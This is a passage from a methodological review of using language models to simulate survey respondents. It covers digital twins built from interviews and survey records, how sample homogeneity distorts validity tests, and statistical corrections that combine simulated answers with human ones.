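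The newer model may account for part of this. The profile was also much more closely related to the questions, which probably helped. Park and colleagues removed the question being predicted, along with questions that nearly duplicated the interview, but a twin's profile still included the person's answers to the rest of the GSS. Someone's views on one aspect of religion or one public institution are a good guide to their views on another. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the GSS questions that counted towards the score, and the answer could be inferred from them for about four in ten. For instance, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

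The advantage disappeared when the profile was less closely related to the task. In the economic games, the average error was 0.27 on a 0–1 scale with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's descriptions of their lives apparently don't help much in predicting how much money they will share with a stranger.

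Interviews much shorter than two hours can also be useful. With a random 80% of each transcript removed, the interview twins matched 67.1% of GSS answers, compared with 69.4% for the full transcript and 60.4% for demographics. The shortened transcripts therefore kept about three-quarters of the full transcripts' gain over demographics.

Rich profiles also roughly halved two faults that appear in comparisons of groups, flattening and stereotyping. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of that of the human answers with demographic profiles, and 87% with the interview and survey answers. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in the human data, 0.57 with demographic profiles and 0.38 with the rich ones. Independent replication would be valuable because three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations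 of people, but access to the interviews is restricted.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, come closest to a second positive result. They used three open models that can run on a single graphics processor to build twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. The profiles contained 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers, and the twins predicted answers to 183 further questions. Qwen3-30B achieved the best correlation when it reasoned before answering, rising from 0.30 with demographics alone to 0.59 with the full profiles. The higher figure is about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found with their full records.

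This correlation is good evidence that a language model can use a long survey record, but weaker evidence that it can predict preferences. Only seven of the 183 questions (3.8%) were about attitudes, values or personality, while about two-thirds concerned migration, housing, employment or income. A model can often infer facts of this kind from what it has read about someone's job, flat and household, but it can't infer their opinion of a new advertisement in the same way. Kinzinger and Hartmann also drew the 183 questions at random from the same pool as the profile questions, so the profile probably included questions closely related to most of them.

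Two of their side results fit this explanation. Choosing the profile questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing at random, so variety of opinion alone does not make a question useful for predicting answers to other questions. The extra information also raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the questions it predicted worst with an empty profile, but by only 2.2 points on those it predicted best. On the easy questions, most people give the same answer, which the model can guess without knowing anything about them.

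Profiles made of raw questions and answers gave higher accuracy than written summaries, though they were nearly three times as long. One woman chose the lowest of six points on a scale about being annoyed when other people get attention, and her summary reduced this to a statement that she does not react annoyed. That leaves out the strength of her answer, which helps distinguish her from someone who chose the second-lowest point.

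### Survey answers, values and group patterns

A richer profile can improve results for a population even when predictions for individuals remain poor. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested this on attitudes to retirement. It used a European survey of people over 50 to compare two profiles of the same people in France, Germany and Spain, one with seven demographic facts and one with about 175 survey answers. A locally run language model used each profile to predict the person's attitude to financial risk, how far ahead they plan, and their financial knowledge.

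Answers simulated from the demographic profiles were too close to the average. On questions with a correct answer, too many were correct and too few were "don't know." The longer profiles reduced both problems but did not remove them.

Garzón and colleagues also tried to replicate an American study of retirement saving. In that study, people saved more if they planned further ahead, tolerated more risk or knew more about retirement, and the effect of each factor depended on the others. Demographic profiles and survey answers both reproduced the separate effects, but only the survey answers reproduced any significant interactions. An interaction depends on people who combine traits in less typical ways, such as knowledgeable people who avoid risk, and simulations based on demographic profiles tend to leave such people out. Even with the survey answers, some effects had the wrong size or direction.

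Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, built profiles from values instead of demographics. They turned each of real people's answers to World Values Survey questions, on topics such as religion, authority and family, into a short description. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 then answered other questions from the survey for ten countries or territories. For most combinations of model and country, the value profiles gave more accurate averages than demographic profiles or the name of the country. The improvement was largest where the models had been least accurate, such as Ghana.

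Naming the country made a large difference with demographic profiles but only a modest one with value profiles, which suggests that the model had been using the country mainly as a clue to values. The simulated answers still varied much less than the real ones. Abels and colleagues warn that better averages do not imply accurate predictions of individuals. The method needs a survey of values from each population, so it can extend human data but not replace it.

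### Details that a model makes up

Long survey records are expensive, and one alternative is to have a language model write the profile. Given a person's age, sex, race and state, the model can invent a job, hobbies, political views and a life story. The profile looks as detailed as a real record, but the model produces every added detail from those demographic facts and random numbers alone. As with repeated draws from one short profile, the details can make simulated respondents differ from each other without improving predictions of who holds which view. They can also shift the average response if the model invents some kinds of people too often.

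In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million profiles, in four versions with increasing amounts of invented content. They then used the profiles to simulate the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Profiles drawn directly from census data came closest to the actual results. The more the models added, the further the simulated vote moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form life stories and answered as the people in them, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election.

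The drift occurred regardless of which model wrote the profiles and which answered the questions. On other topics, invented details moved answers towards environmentally friendly cars and other progressive choices, although there were no human answers to compare these with. A long profile is therefore not necessarily a good one, because its value depends on how much of it came from a real person.

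### Missing information and unused information

When a twin fails, either its profile lacks the relevant facts or the model does not use them properly. A better model can help only with the second problem. Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison of policy questions with other questions cannot show which explanation is right, but another of their analyses gives a partial answer.

They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, to the same records given to the twins. For each question, they trained the regression on some participants to relate the items in a record to the answer, then used it to predict the deviations of other participants.

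| Human answers | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |

The figures are de-meaned R². The records evidently contained two to three times as much usable information as the language models extracted. A high score on a thriftiness test helps predict someone's answer to a new question only if you know how thrifty people answer that question. The regression learned this from human answers, while the language models had to guess it from their training. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned badly. Some of it comes from missing knowledge about the population, which other people's answers could supply.

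Better use of these records would still leave much unexplained. In Twin-2K-500, the regression's 15.35% is only a quarter of the 61.2% retest ceiling. A more flexible method might do better, since the regression modeled only linear relationships and left out people's free-text answers. But the regression was fitted to about 1,600 people, so it is unlikely to have missed three-quarters of the predictive information in the records. More plausibly, a record of personality, ability and economic preferences does not contain most of what determines people's answers to questions about unfamiliar scenarios.

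The results are different on the GSS. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, another conventional method, on other participants' answers, using demographics and the rest of the survey as inputs. The trees predicted 72.6% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with survey answers in the profile and 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. The language model achieved three-quarters of the trees' improvement over the most common answer without seeing anyone's answers to the target question. A recent model appears to use closely related answers fairly well when the profile contains them.

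The choice of questions therefore probably matters more than their number when building twins. A company that wants to predict reactions to new food products should ask people about food rather than rely on a long personality test. The most informative record is the person's own earlier answer to the same question, but there is little need for a twin when that answer is available. Answers to related questions are the practical substitute, and they can be added to the profile or used to adjust the model's predictions afterwards.

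## How the make-up of the human sample changes a validity test

A validity test compares simulated answers with real ones to decide whether a simulator (a language model with its profiles and prompts) is good enough to use. The result depends partly on who gave the real answers. When those people are more alike, some scores fall even though the simulator's errors stay the same size, and other scores rise.

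### Range restriction

A university's entrance exam can predict grades well among all applicants but poorly among admitted students, because they all have high exam scores. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it also applies when simulated answers are tested against those of a homogeneous human sample.

Suppose a straight line relates the simulator's prediction X to the real answer Y:

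Y = a + bX + e

Here e is the part of the answer that the prediction does not explain. If the predictions in a broad sample have standard deviation s, the answers have standard deviation t, and the correlation between them is r, then the slope b is rt/s and the variance of e is (1 − r²)t².

Now take a narrower sample in which the standard deviation of the predictions is only u times as large. If the line and the variance of e stay the same, the predictions account for r²u²t² of the variance in the answers, and the total variance is (1 − r² + r²u²)t². The new correlation is the square root of the share that the predictions account for:

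r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is √0.79, so r' is about 0.225. The share of variance explained drops from 25% to about 5%, even though the simulator is the same.

The minimum-wage example shows which simulators are worst affected. Its two groups average 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of 25 in each, and Model A gives everyone their group's average. Suppose a Model D also gets the group averages right but uses information about individuals to explain 100 of the 625 points of variance within each group.

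| Share of the sample from the first group | Correlation, Model A | Correlation, Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 100% | none | 0.40 |

The typical error is 25 points for Model A and 22.9 for Model D in every row, and only the correlations change. Model A's predictions differ only between groups, so as one group comes to dominate the sample, u shrinks towards zero and so does the correlation. Any simulator whose profiles contain only demographics has this problem when the sample is uniform on those demographics. Model D loses only the part of its correlation that came from group membership.

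The formula is valid only if the same regression line holds within groups as between them, and simulated answers often break that condition. Model B draws its answers at random from each group's true distribution, so its correlation within a group is zero. The formula instead predicts 0.13, because Model B's correlation in the mixed sample is 0.14 and its answers vary almost as much in one group as in both (u is 0.93). To learn how a simulator performs within a group, researchers therefore have to measure its performance in that group alone.

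### High scores from group membership alone

In the two-party example, 95% of each party's supporters vote for its candidate. A simulator that always predicts a vote for the party listed in the profile is right for 95% of voters, and its predictions correlate at 0.9 with the real votes. If the researcher tests it on Republicans alone, it is still right 95% of the time, but it predicts the same vote for every Republican, so it cannot identify any of the 5% who defect. In this narrow sample, the simulator would look excellent if the researcher reported accuracy and useless if the researcher reported correlation.

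Both reports would be correct. Accuracy is high in the narrow sample because its members nearly all agree. Argyle and colleagues found high correlations for GPT-3 in 2023 using national samples with party in the profile, so their results can't show whether the model could distinguish between two Republicans.

### The same simulator in different groups

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, show how much a mixed sample can hide. They used about 30 models to simulate the answers of more than 17,000 respondents to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. The error for each question is the gap between the real and simulated percentages of people who support the policy. The table gives the median error in percentage points for four of the newer models.

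| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash has one of the lowest errors of any model for the whole sample. If the errors for the three parties are averaged instead, weighted by party size, it has one of the highest (21.7 points) and GPT-4.1 nano has the lowest (14.5). The best model therefore depends on whether errors for different parties can cancel out. Every model has a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats, so a test on a mostly Democratic sample, such as students at many American universities, would make them all look more accurate.

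Shor and colleagues also conclude that performance gets much worse for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans, but their detailed figures, which are for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, support a narrower claim. The average error was no larger for Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for White Republicans (29.0 points). However, the model identified the majority position among Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 questions, compared with 25 for White Republicans. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so an error of the same size more often puts the simulated majority on the wrong side. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans. For a group that small, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 9 points either way, so the real majority is itself uncertain.

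Small differences between groups can also come from the prompt. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 respondents 100 times, with the facts in a different random order each time. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 points apart. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and a typical run was within 1 to 4 points of the average. Still, if one study tests a simulator on students and another tests it on the public with the facts in a different order, a gap of a few points between their results may not reflect any difference between students and the public.

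Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, found the same cancellation in its June 2026 test of GPT-5.4. Across 16 questions, the simulated percentages were off by an average of 6.6 points for the whole population, but by 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The error hardly changed when Verasight raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, so the number of respondents was not the cause.

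Most studies have found simulated partisans too extreme, but Verasight's were too close to an even split. This may be because Verasight built its profiles by taking demographic facts from census records and using separate statistical models to fill in each person's party, ideology and past vote. Separate models can produce combinations that are rare in reality, such as a very liberal Republican, and the answers from such profiles would pull their party's results towards the middle.

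*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), an earlier Verasight report, compared simulated answers from GPT-4o mini with a June 2025 poll of 1,500 Americans. The simulation overstated Black respondents' disapproval of President Trump's performance, at 85% against 70% in the poll. The figure for Hispanic respondents was off by 4 points. The average error was 4 points for the population and 8 for the demographic groups. A company might have approved this simulator after testing it on Hispanic customers alone, but would probably have rejected it after testing it on Black customers alone.

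### Contested questions and unusual respondents

The demographic make-up of a sample can matter less than how typical its members' answers are. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested digital twins of members of a Dutch survey panel. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 received profiles based on answers from before 2023 and predicted the same people's later answers. Each of the two tasks included 500 people.

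The first task covered regularly repeated questions on subjects such as health, work and politics. Accuracy hardly varied with gender, age or type of household. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with a profile of 34 background facts, and 53.1% when the profile also contained a summary of the person's earlier answers and the earlier answers most closely related to the questions.

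The results varied much more when Jia and colleagues sorted the second task, on one-off surveys, in a different way. They divided the questions into five levels by how much people disagreed, and the people into five levels by how common their answers were. A person's rarity score is the average, over all questions, of

1 − share of respondents who gave the same answer

Gemini 3 Flash, when given the fullest profile, performed best at predicting typical people's answers to questions that drew little disagreement. Its F1 score there was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong predictions and missed answers. The score fell as questions became more contested and people less typical.

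Much of this pattern would appear even without a language model. If 90% of people choose the same option, a rule that always predicts that option is right about them and wrong about everyone else. It therefore also works best for typical people on uncontested questions. Jia and colleagues left this rule out because it needs human answers to the target question, but comparing the model with it would have shown how much of the 0.75 reflected information about individuals. Their sampling also favoured panel members who had answered many questions, and such diligent people may be easier to predict.

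Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They took 20 questions from each of four German and American surveys. Respondents disagreed very little on half of the questions and a great deal on the other half. Six Llama and Qwen models answered with and without profiles of five facts chosen for each question. Adding the profiles brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones on the contested questions, but moved them further away on the questions where most people agreed.

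The two studies measured different things. Jia and colleagues' F1 score compares each prediction with the answer of the same person, while Fröhling and colleagues compared the distribution of all simulated answers with the distribution of all real ones. An invented pair of yes-or-no questions shows how the two scores can disagree:

| | Uncontested question | Contested question |
|---|---|---|
| Real split | 95–5 | 50–50 |
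| What the simulator does | gives everyone the majority answer | is right about 70% of the people on each side |
| Individuals predicted correctly | 95% | 70% |
| Simulated split | 100–0 | 50–50 |

The simulator predicts individuals' answers more accurately on the uncontested question, but it reproduces the distribution of answers exactly only on the contested one. Without a profile, a model tends to repeat one answer, which causes little error when people agree but a lot when they don't.

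Both results matter for homogeneous samples because how contested a question is depends on who is sampled. A question about gun laws can divide the country evenly even when nearly all Democrats agree on the answer. If a researcher switches from a national sample to a Democratic one, the same simulator will probably predict individuals' answers more accurately, and the profiles will have less to contribute.

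Filtering the answers has a similar effect. In the study by Shor and colleagues, the models gave a confidence rating with each answer. Among the larger models that can run on a researcher's own computer, 70% of all answers were correct, compared with 78% of high-confidence answers. A test that keeps only the high-confidence answers covers an easier set of people and questions, and its result does not apply to the rest.

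### When a narrow sample matters less

The case for testing on whoever is available is strongest for experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read a message, and the effect is the difference in average answers between those who read it and those who didn't. Suppose a population has two demographic groups, and an argument for a higher minimum wage raises average support from 40 to 45 in one and from 60 to 65 in the other. A sample from either group gives the right effect, 5 points, but the wrong level of support for the population.

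Mullinix and colleagues found that effects on Mechanical Turk agreed well with those in national samples, but their comparison didn't explain why. The effects could have been much the same for everyone, or could have differed in ways unrelated to who joins an online panel. To decide between these explanations, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 experiments, each run once on a nationally representative sample and once on Mechanical Turk, with 101,745 individual responses in all. They estimated each experiment's effect separately in up to 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

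Of 393 pairs of subgroup estimates, 59 (15%) differed significantly between the national and Mechanical Turk samples, and no pair had significant effects in opposite directions. Within a single experiment, the subgroups with larger effects in the national sample were mostly not those with larger effects on Mechanical Turk. If effects had differed substantially between subgroups, the same subgroups should have had larger effects in both samples. Coppock and colleagues conclude that most of the effects were similar for everyone.

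The same arithmetic can keep a simulator's errors from affecting its forecast. Model C puts the two groups' averages at 30 and 70 instead of 40 and 60. If the argument raises its answers by 5 points in each group, it still forecasts the effect correctly, because the errors in the starting levels cancel out. But this success is weak evidence that it can simulate varied preferences, because a simulator needs no information about how people differ to forecast an effect that is the same for everyone. The experiments also need to be new to the model, since Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced a famous experiment on default options but not a new one.

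The defence fails when the effect differs from person to person. If the argument raises support by 10 points in the first group and not at all in the second, a sample from the first group shows an effect twice the population's 5 points. Growth mindset interventions, which teach students that they can develop their abilities, may be a real case. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* describes how proponents of these interventions first claimed large gains for students overall but now expect gains mainly in certain groups, such as students at risk of doing badly. If they are right, a simulator tested on successful students would be tested on the people the intervention helps least.

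Even without such differences, support for a policy can't rise much in a group that already backs it almost unanimously. Coppock and colleagues add that their subgroups were fairly small and their categories coarse (race was only white or nonwhite), so they could have missed modest differences. All the experiments took place online with Americans, and most concerned social and political attitudes. The researchers reject the conclusion that any convenience sample suits any experiment.

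### Tuning on a narrow sample

A researcher can also make the reverse mistake of adjusting a simulator to match a narrow sample and then using it to simulate a broad population. Shor and colleagues repeat a warning by Sarstedt and colleagues (2024) that a silicon sample fitted too closely to one human sample may not match others.

With Model C, correcting the error in one group increases it in the other. Suppose the researcher has real answers only from the first group, where the true average is 40 and Model C's is 30. Adding 10 points to every simulated answer removes the error in that group. In the second group, where the true average is 60, the same change moves the simulated average from 70 to 80, doubling the error. The simulated population average, which was correct at 50, rises to 60.

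Correcting the spread as well makes things worse. Model C's standard deviation is 10 within each group and the real one is 25, so the researcher might stretch the answers with the rule

new answer = 40 + 2.5 × (old answer − 30)

This reproduces the first group's average and standard deviation exactly. In the second group, the average becomes 140 on a scale that ends at 100. If the researcher caps the answers at 100, about 95% of the simulated people in that group answer 100. The researcher could not have foreseen this from the first group's data, because Model C's main fault is that it doubles the real gap between the groups.

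A fixed adjustment cannot correct for a narrow sample of students, because students do not differ from the general public in a consistent direction. A simulator tuned on students could therefore be wrong about the public in either direction.

### A test procedure

Some checks need few or no human answers. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women or as an average person. They first checked whether the average person's rating fell between those of men and women, as it must if the overall and group ratings are consistent. They also checked whether the simulated men and women differed where researchers expected them to, which was on claims about abortion but not on trivial claims, such as that a circle is round.

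No model met both expectations, which were a gender gap on abortion claims and no gap on trivial ones. GPT-5 mini showed a small but significant gap on the trivial claims and none on abortion. The trivial claims are the more useful test, because a model that stereotypes will easily show a gap where one is expected. One 2023 version of GPT-3.5 counted as meeting the expectation on abortion even though its gap was 3.4 points on a scale that ended at 6.

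Testing a simulator that passes such checks requires a human sample with at least two groups that are likely to disagree, and a mix of contested and uncontested questions. The researcher should then compare the average, the spread and the correlation with real answers separately in each group. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for twins with full records, requires roughly 194 respondents per group. With smaller groups, the researcher can subtract each group's average from its answers, separately for real and simulated answers, and then calculate one correlation across all the groups. This removes the differences between groups, just as de-meaned R² removes the differences between questions.

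Simple baselines belong beside every score. The most useful are the most common answer to each question, the item mean and the average of the person's group. The details matter, as Shor and colleagues' main score illustrates. It is the proportionate reduction in error, the share of a baseline's mistakes that the model avoids:

(baseline's errors − model's errors) / baseline's errors

The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, got 72.1% of answers right and scored 0.346. These two figures imply that the baseline was right only 57% of the time. That is low for questions that include background checks for gun buyers, which nearly all Americans support. The baseline may have predicted the same answer for all 30 questions. A baseline that predicted the majority answer to each question would presumably be harder to beat.

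The retest ceiling also depends on the sample, so at least some members of each group should answer the same questions twice. In the minimum-wage example, lasting differences between people account for 400 of the 625 points of variance within each group, so the ceiling there is 64%. In the mixed sample it is 69%, because the difference between the groups lasts too. Model D explains 28% of the variance in the mixed sample, which is 40% of what is possible, but only 16% within a group, which is 25% of what is possible.

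Verasight's benchmark is good for averages and percentages. Verasight repeatedly drew 1,000 people from its real survey data and measured how far each draw was from the full results, which shows how much error an ordinary poll of that size would have. The calculation has to be repeated for each group because smaller samples have larger errors. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, chance alone produces an average error of 1.3 points with 1,000 people and 3.6 points with 121.

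The researcher should set the order of the facts in the profile before looking at any results, or average the results over several orders. If the simulator has been tuned on human answers, the test should include at least one whole group left out of the tuning, preferably the one that differs most from the rest.

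## Correcting simulated populations and groups with human answers

A human sample collected to test a simulator can also correct it. The researcher measures how far off the simulated answers are for the people in the sample, then removes that error from the answers of a much larger set of simulated respondents. The resulting average can be unbiased even if the simulation is badly biased, but the number of interviews this saves depends on how well the model distinguishes between people.

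### The basic correction

Suppose a model simulates everyone in a large population from their profiles, and 62% of the simulated people approve of a new policy. The researcher then picks 200 of the real people at random and asks them. Of the 200, 48% approve, but the model had predicted 60% for them. The model's prediction for this group was 12 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 12 from 62 and estimates that 50% of the population approves.

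With N simulated people, of whom n also gave a real answer Y, and with f for the simulated answer, the estimate is

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

where the first sum runs over everyone and the second over the people asked.

The result is 50% rather than 48% because the model predicted slightly less approval among the 200 than in the whole population. If its predictions are informative at all, the sample probably contains a few too many opponents by chance. The model's bias cancels out because it raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount.

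This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, point out that it follows the classical difference estimator of survey statistics, which is older than language models.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, set out two conditions for correcting simulated answers with human ones. The people asked must come from the same population as the profiles, or the researcher must know how to reweight their answers, and the model must not have learned from those answers. A model trained on the 200 answers would predict them unusually well, so the correction would be too small for everyone else.

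A homogeneous sample usually breaks the first condition, because a correction measured on students, for example, can be wrong for everyone else. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension by Guerdan and colleagues for convenience samples. The extension remains valid if the researcher has correctly modelled either who takes part or how people answer, but a sample of students alone gives little help in modelling how other people answer.

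### How many interviews the correction saves

The plain human average is also unbiased, so the only reason to add simulated answers is precision. A more general version of the estimator gives them a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the people asked)

In the example this is 48 + 2λ, which gives 50% at full weight and 48% at zero. The most precise estimate comes from

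λ = ρ × (standard deviation of real answers / standard deviation of simulated answers)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. If the simulated sample is very large, the part of the variance that the interviews still have to average out is then 1 − ρ² of the original. The sample is as precise as an ordinary one of size

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation, ρ | Gain | What 200 interviews are worth |
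|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.4 | 19% | 238 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 313 |
| 0.8 | 178% | 556 |

Flattening does no harm here because the weight λ rescales the simulated answers, but weak correlation with real answers limits how much they help. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from full survey records had a correlation of about 0.2, which would add only 4% to the effective sample size. The choice of weight also matters. If real and simulated answers are equally spread out and correlate at 0.2, giving the simulated answers full weight makes 200 interviews worth only 125, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

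Model answers correlate less with human answers in narrow samples, so they increase the effective sample size less. In the minimum-wage example, Model D gets both group averages right and predicts some of the variation within each group. It would increase the effective sample by 38% in the mixed population but by only 19% in a single group. Model A, which gives everyone their group's average, would add 16% in the mixed population and nothing in a single group. A pollster who knows that the two groups are equally large can get the same 16% without a language model by weighting the groups equally.

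Measured gains are mostly at the low end of the table. Wei and Zhu corrected estimates for 83 opinion and health outcomes from two American surveys, using census data on many more people. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The effective sample rose to at most 11,275, which implies a correlation of about 0.35.

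Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found an even smaller improvement. The correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% on the Twin-2K-500 questions with GPT-4o, and by 1.5% on a 2024 political survey with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of the 133 in the second. On polarised subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, the model often gave nearly everyone the same answer, which left little for the correction to use.

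They gained more by deciding which questions to ask more people. The best number of interviews for a question is proportional to √A, where A is the variance that remains after the correction. For example, if 800 interviews are split between two questions with A values of 0.25 and 0.09, the first gets 500 and the second 300. A is unknown before the survey, so they used earlier surveys to predict it from the question's wording. Together with the correction, this reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%. Most of that gain probably comes from knowing which questions divide people, since the language model's answers removed so little of the variance.

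### Prompting, fine-tuning and correction compared

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of ways to use a few human answers. The researchers call the correction "rectification", and they used three American survey questions. For one, about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers estimated average energy intake from those lists. The other two, from Pew, asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' and to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions.

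Four small models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) simulated the answers, and 100 human answers corrected them. The errors in the table are percentages of the true average, averaged over the three questions. The last column gives the lowest and highest gain among those questions.

| How the model answered | Error before | Error after | Gain in effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
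| Demographic profile | 56% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Profile with a description based on past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuned on the survey's earlier waves | 35% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuned on group distributions from other questions | 86% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

The fall in error came almost entirely from the human answers. The average weight on the model was 0.15 for the food question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The largest gain in effective sample size was only 14%, so 100 people with the model were about as informative as 114 without it. That gain was on the food question, where the description drew on what the same person had eaten on another day. With full weight on the model, the effective sample shrank by about a third or more on average under every method.

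The researchers also divided 1,000 human answers to the food question between fine-tuning and correction. The correction needs answers from people the model has not learned from, so no answer could be used for both. The error was lowest when 20% of the answers went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning increased the effective sample size more, but made the estimates more biased and less certain.

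A single correction for the whole population can also make the estimates for one group less accurate. After fine-tuning, the correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. It reduced the error for the other five groups that Krsteski and colleagues checked. A researcher who cares about a particular group therefore needs enough human answers from that group to check its estimates separately.

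For the food question, Krsteski and colleagues also looked at white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kg and followed no special diet. The model received the same description for each woman, but their intake on the day ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kcal. Some of this spread is day-to-day variation. Before any correction, the model fine-tuned on earlier answers missed the population average by only 7%, but its average error for individuals was 815 kcal, nearly half the average intake of 1,766 kcal.

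### Using the overall result to estimate a group

A researcher can also ask a model directly what share of a population would choose each answer, then average that estimate with human data. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a model as worth *r* respondents if the average squared error of its estimates equals that of a random sample of *r* people. On a question that splits 60–40, a model that misses by 10 percentage points is worth 24 respondents.

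Sixteen models, up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 older survey questions, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls newer than the models. Averaging a model's estimate with *n* interviews, as if it were *r* extra respondents, makes the sample worth *n* + *r*. This adds a fixed number of respondents, whereas prediction-powered inference adds a percentage, so it helps most when there are few interviews. With 20 interviews, a model worth 23 respondents makes the sample worth 43, whereas prediction-powered inference at a correlation of 0.2 would make it worth 21. However, the average keeps part of the model's bias. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and researchers cannot tell beforehand which questions those are.

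The most useful result for small groups came from combining a model's estimates with a poll of the whole population. Suppose a model estimates 62% approval overall and 70% in one group, and a poll finds 50% overall. The researcher can add the model's 8-point gap to the poll result and estimate 58% for the group. This works when the model's error is about the same for the group as for the population.

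Bang and colleagues tested this on twenty demographic and political groups in weekly American polls from October and November 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Estimate for the group | Worth, in members of the group |
|---|---|
| The real overall result, for every group | 15 |
| The model alone | 27 |
| The real overall result plus the model's gap | 116 |
| The model, with the real overall result in the prompt | 163 |

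A random sample of 163 people has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on an evenly split question, so this is a usable small poll of a group the researcher may not have been able to reach. However, the correction doesn't remove stereotyping. Model C gets the overall average right but doubles the gap between its two groups, so adding that gap to the true overall average gives the same exaggerated answers. The test also covered only the share of people giving each answer to each question. Bang and colleagues advise using human samples for anything that depends on how answers to different questions are related.

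### Fine-tuning on how a group answers

The methods so far correct an estimate and leave the simulated answers as they were. Fine-tuning changes the answers. One approach takes a group's real answer shares for many questions, *p*, and trains the model's probabilities, *q*, to match them by minimising

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training on individual answers has the same result if the prompts contain only demographics, because the same prompt is then paired with different answers in the group's real proportions.

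What the model learns may not carry over to different questions. The last row of Krsteski and colleagues' table shows results for this approach, with 3,229 Pew questions and 22 groups. Its average error of 86% came mostly from the food question, where, across the models tested, its intake estimates were off by 181% of the true average. On the two Pew questions, its errors were 45% and 33%.

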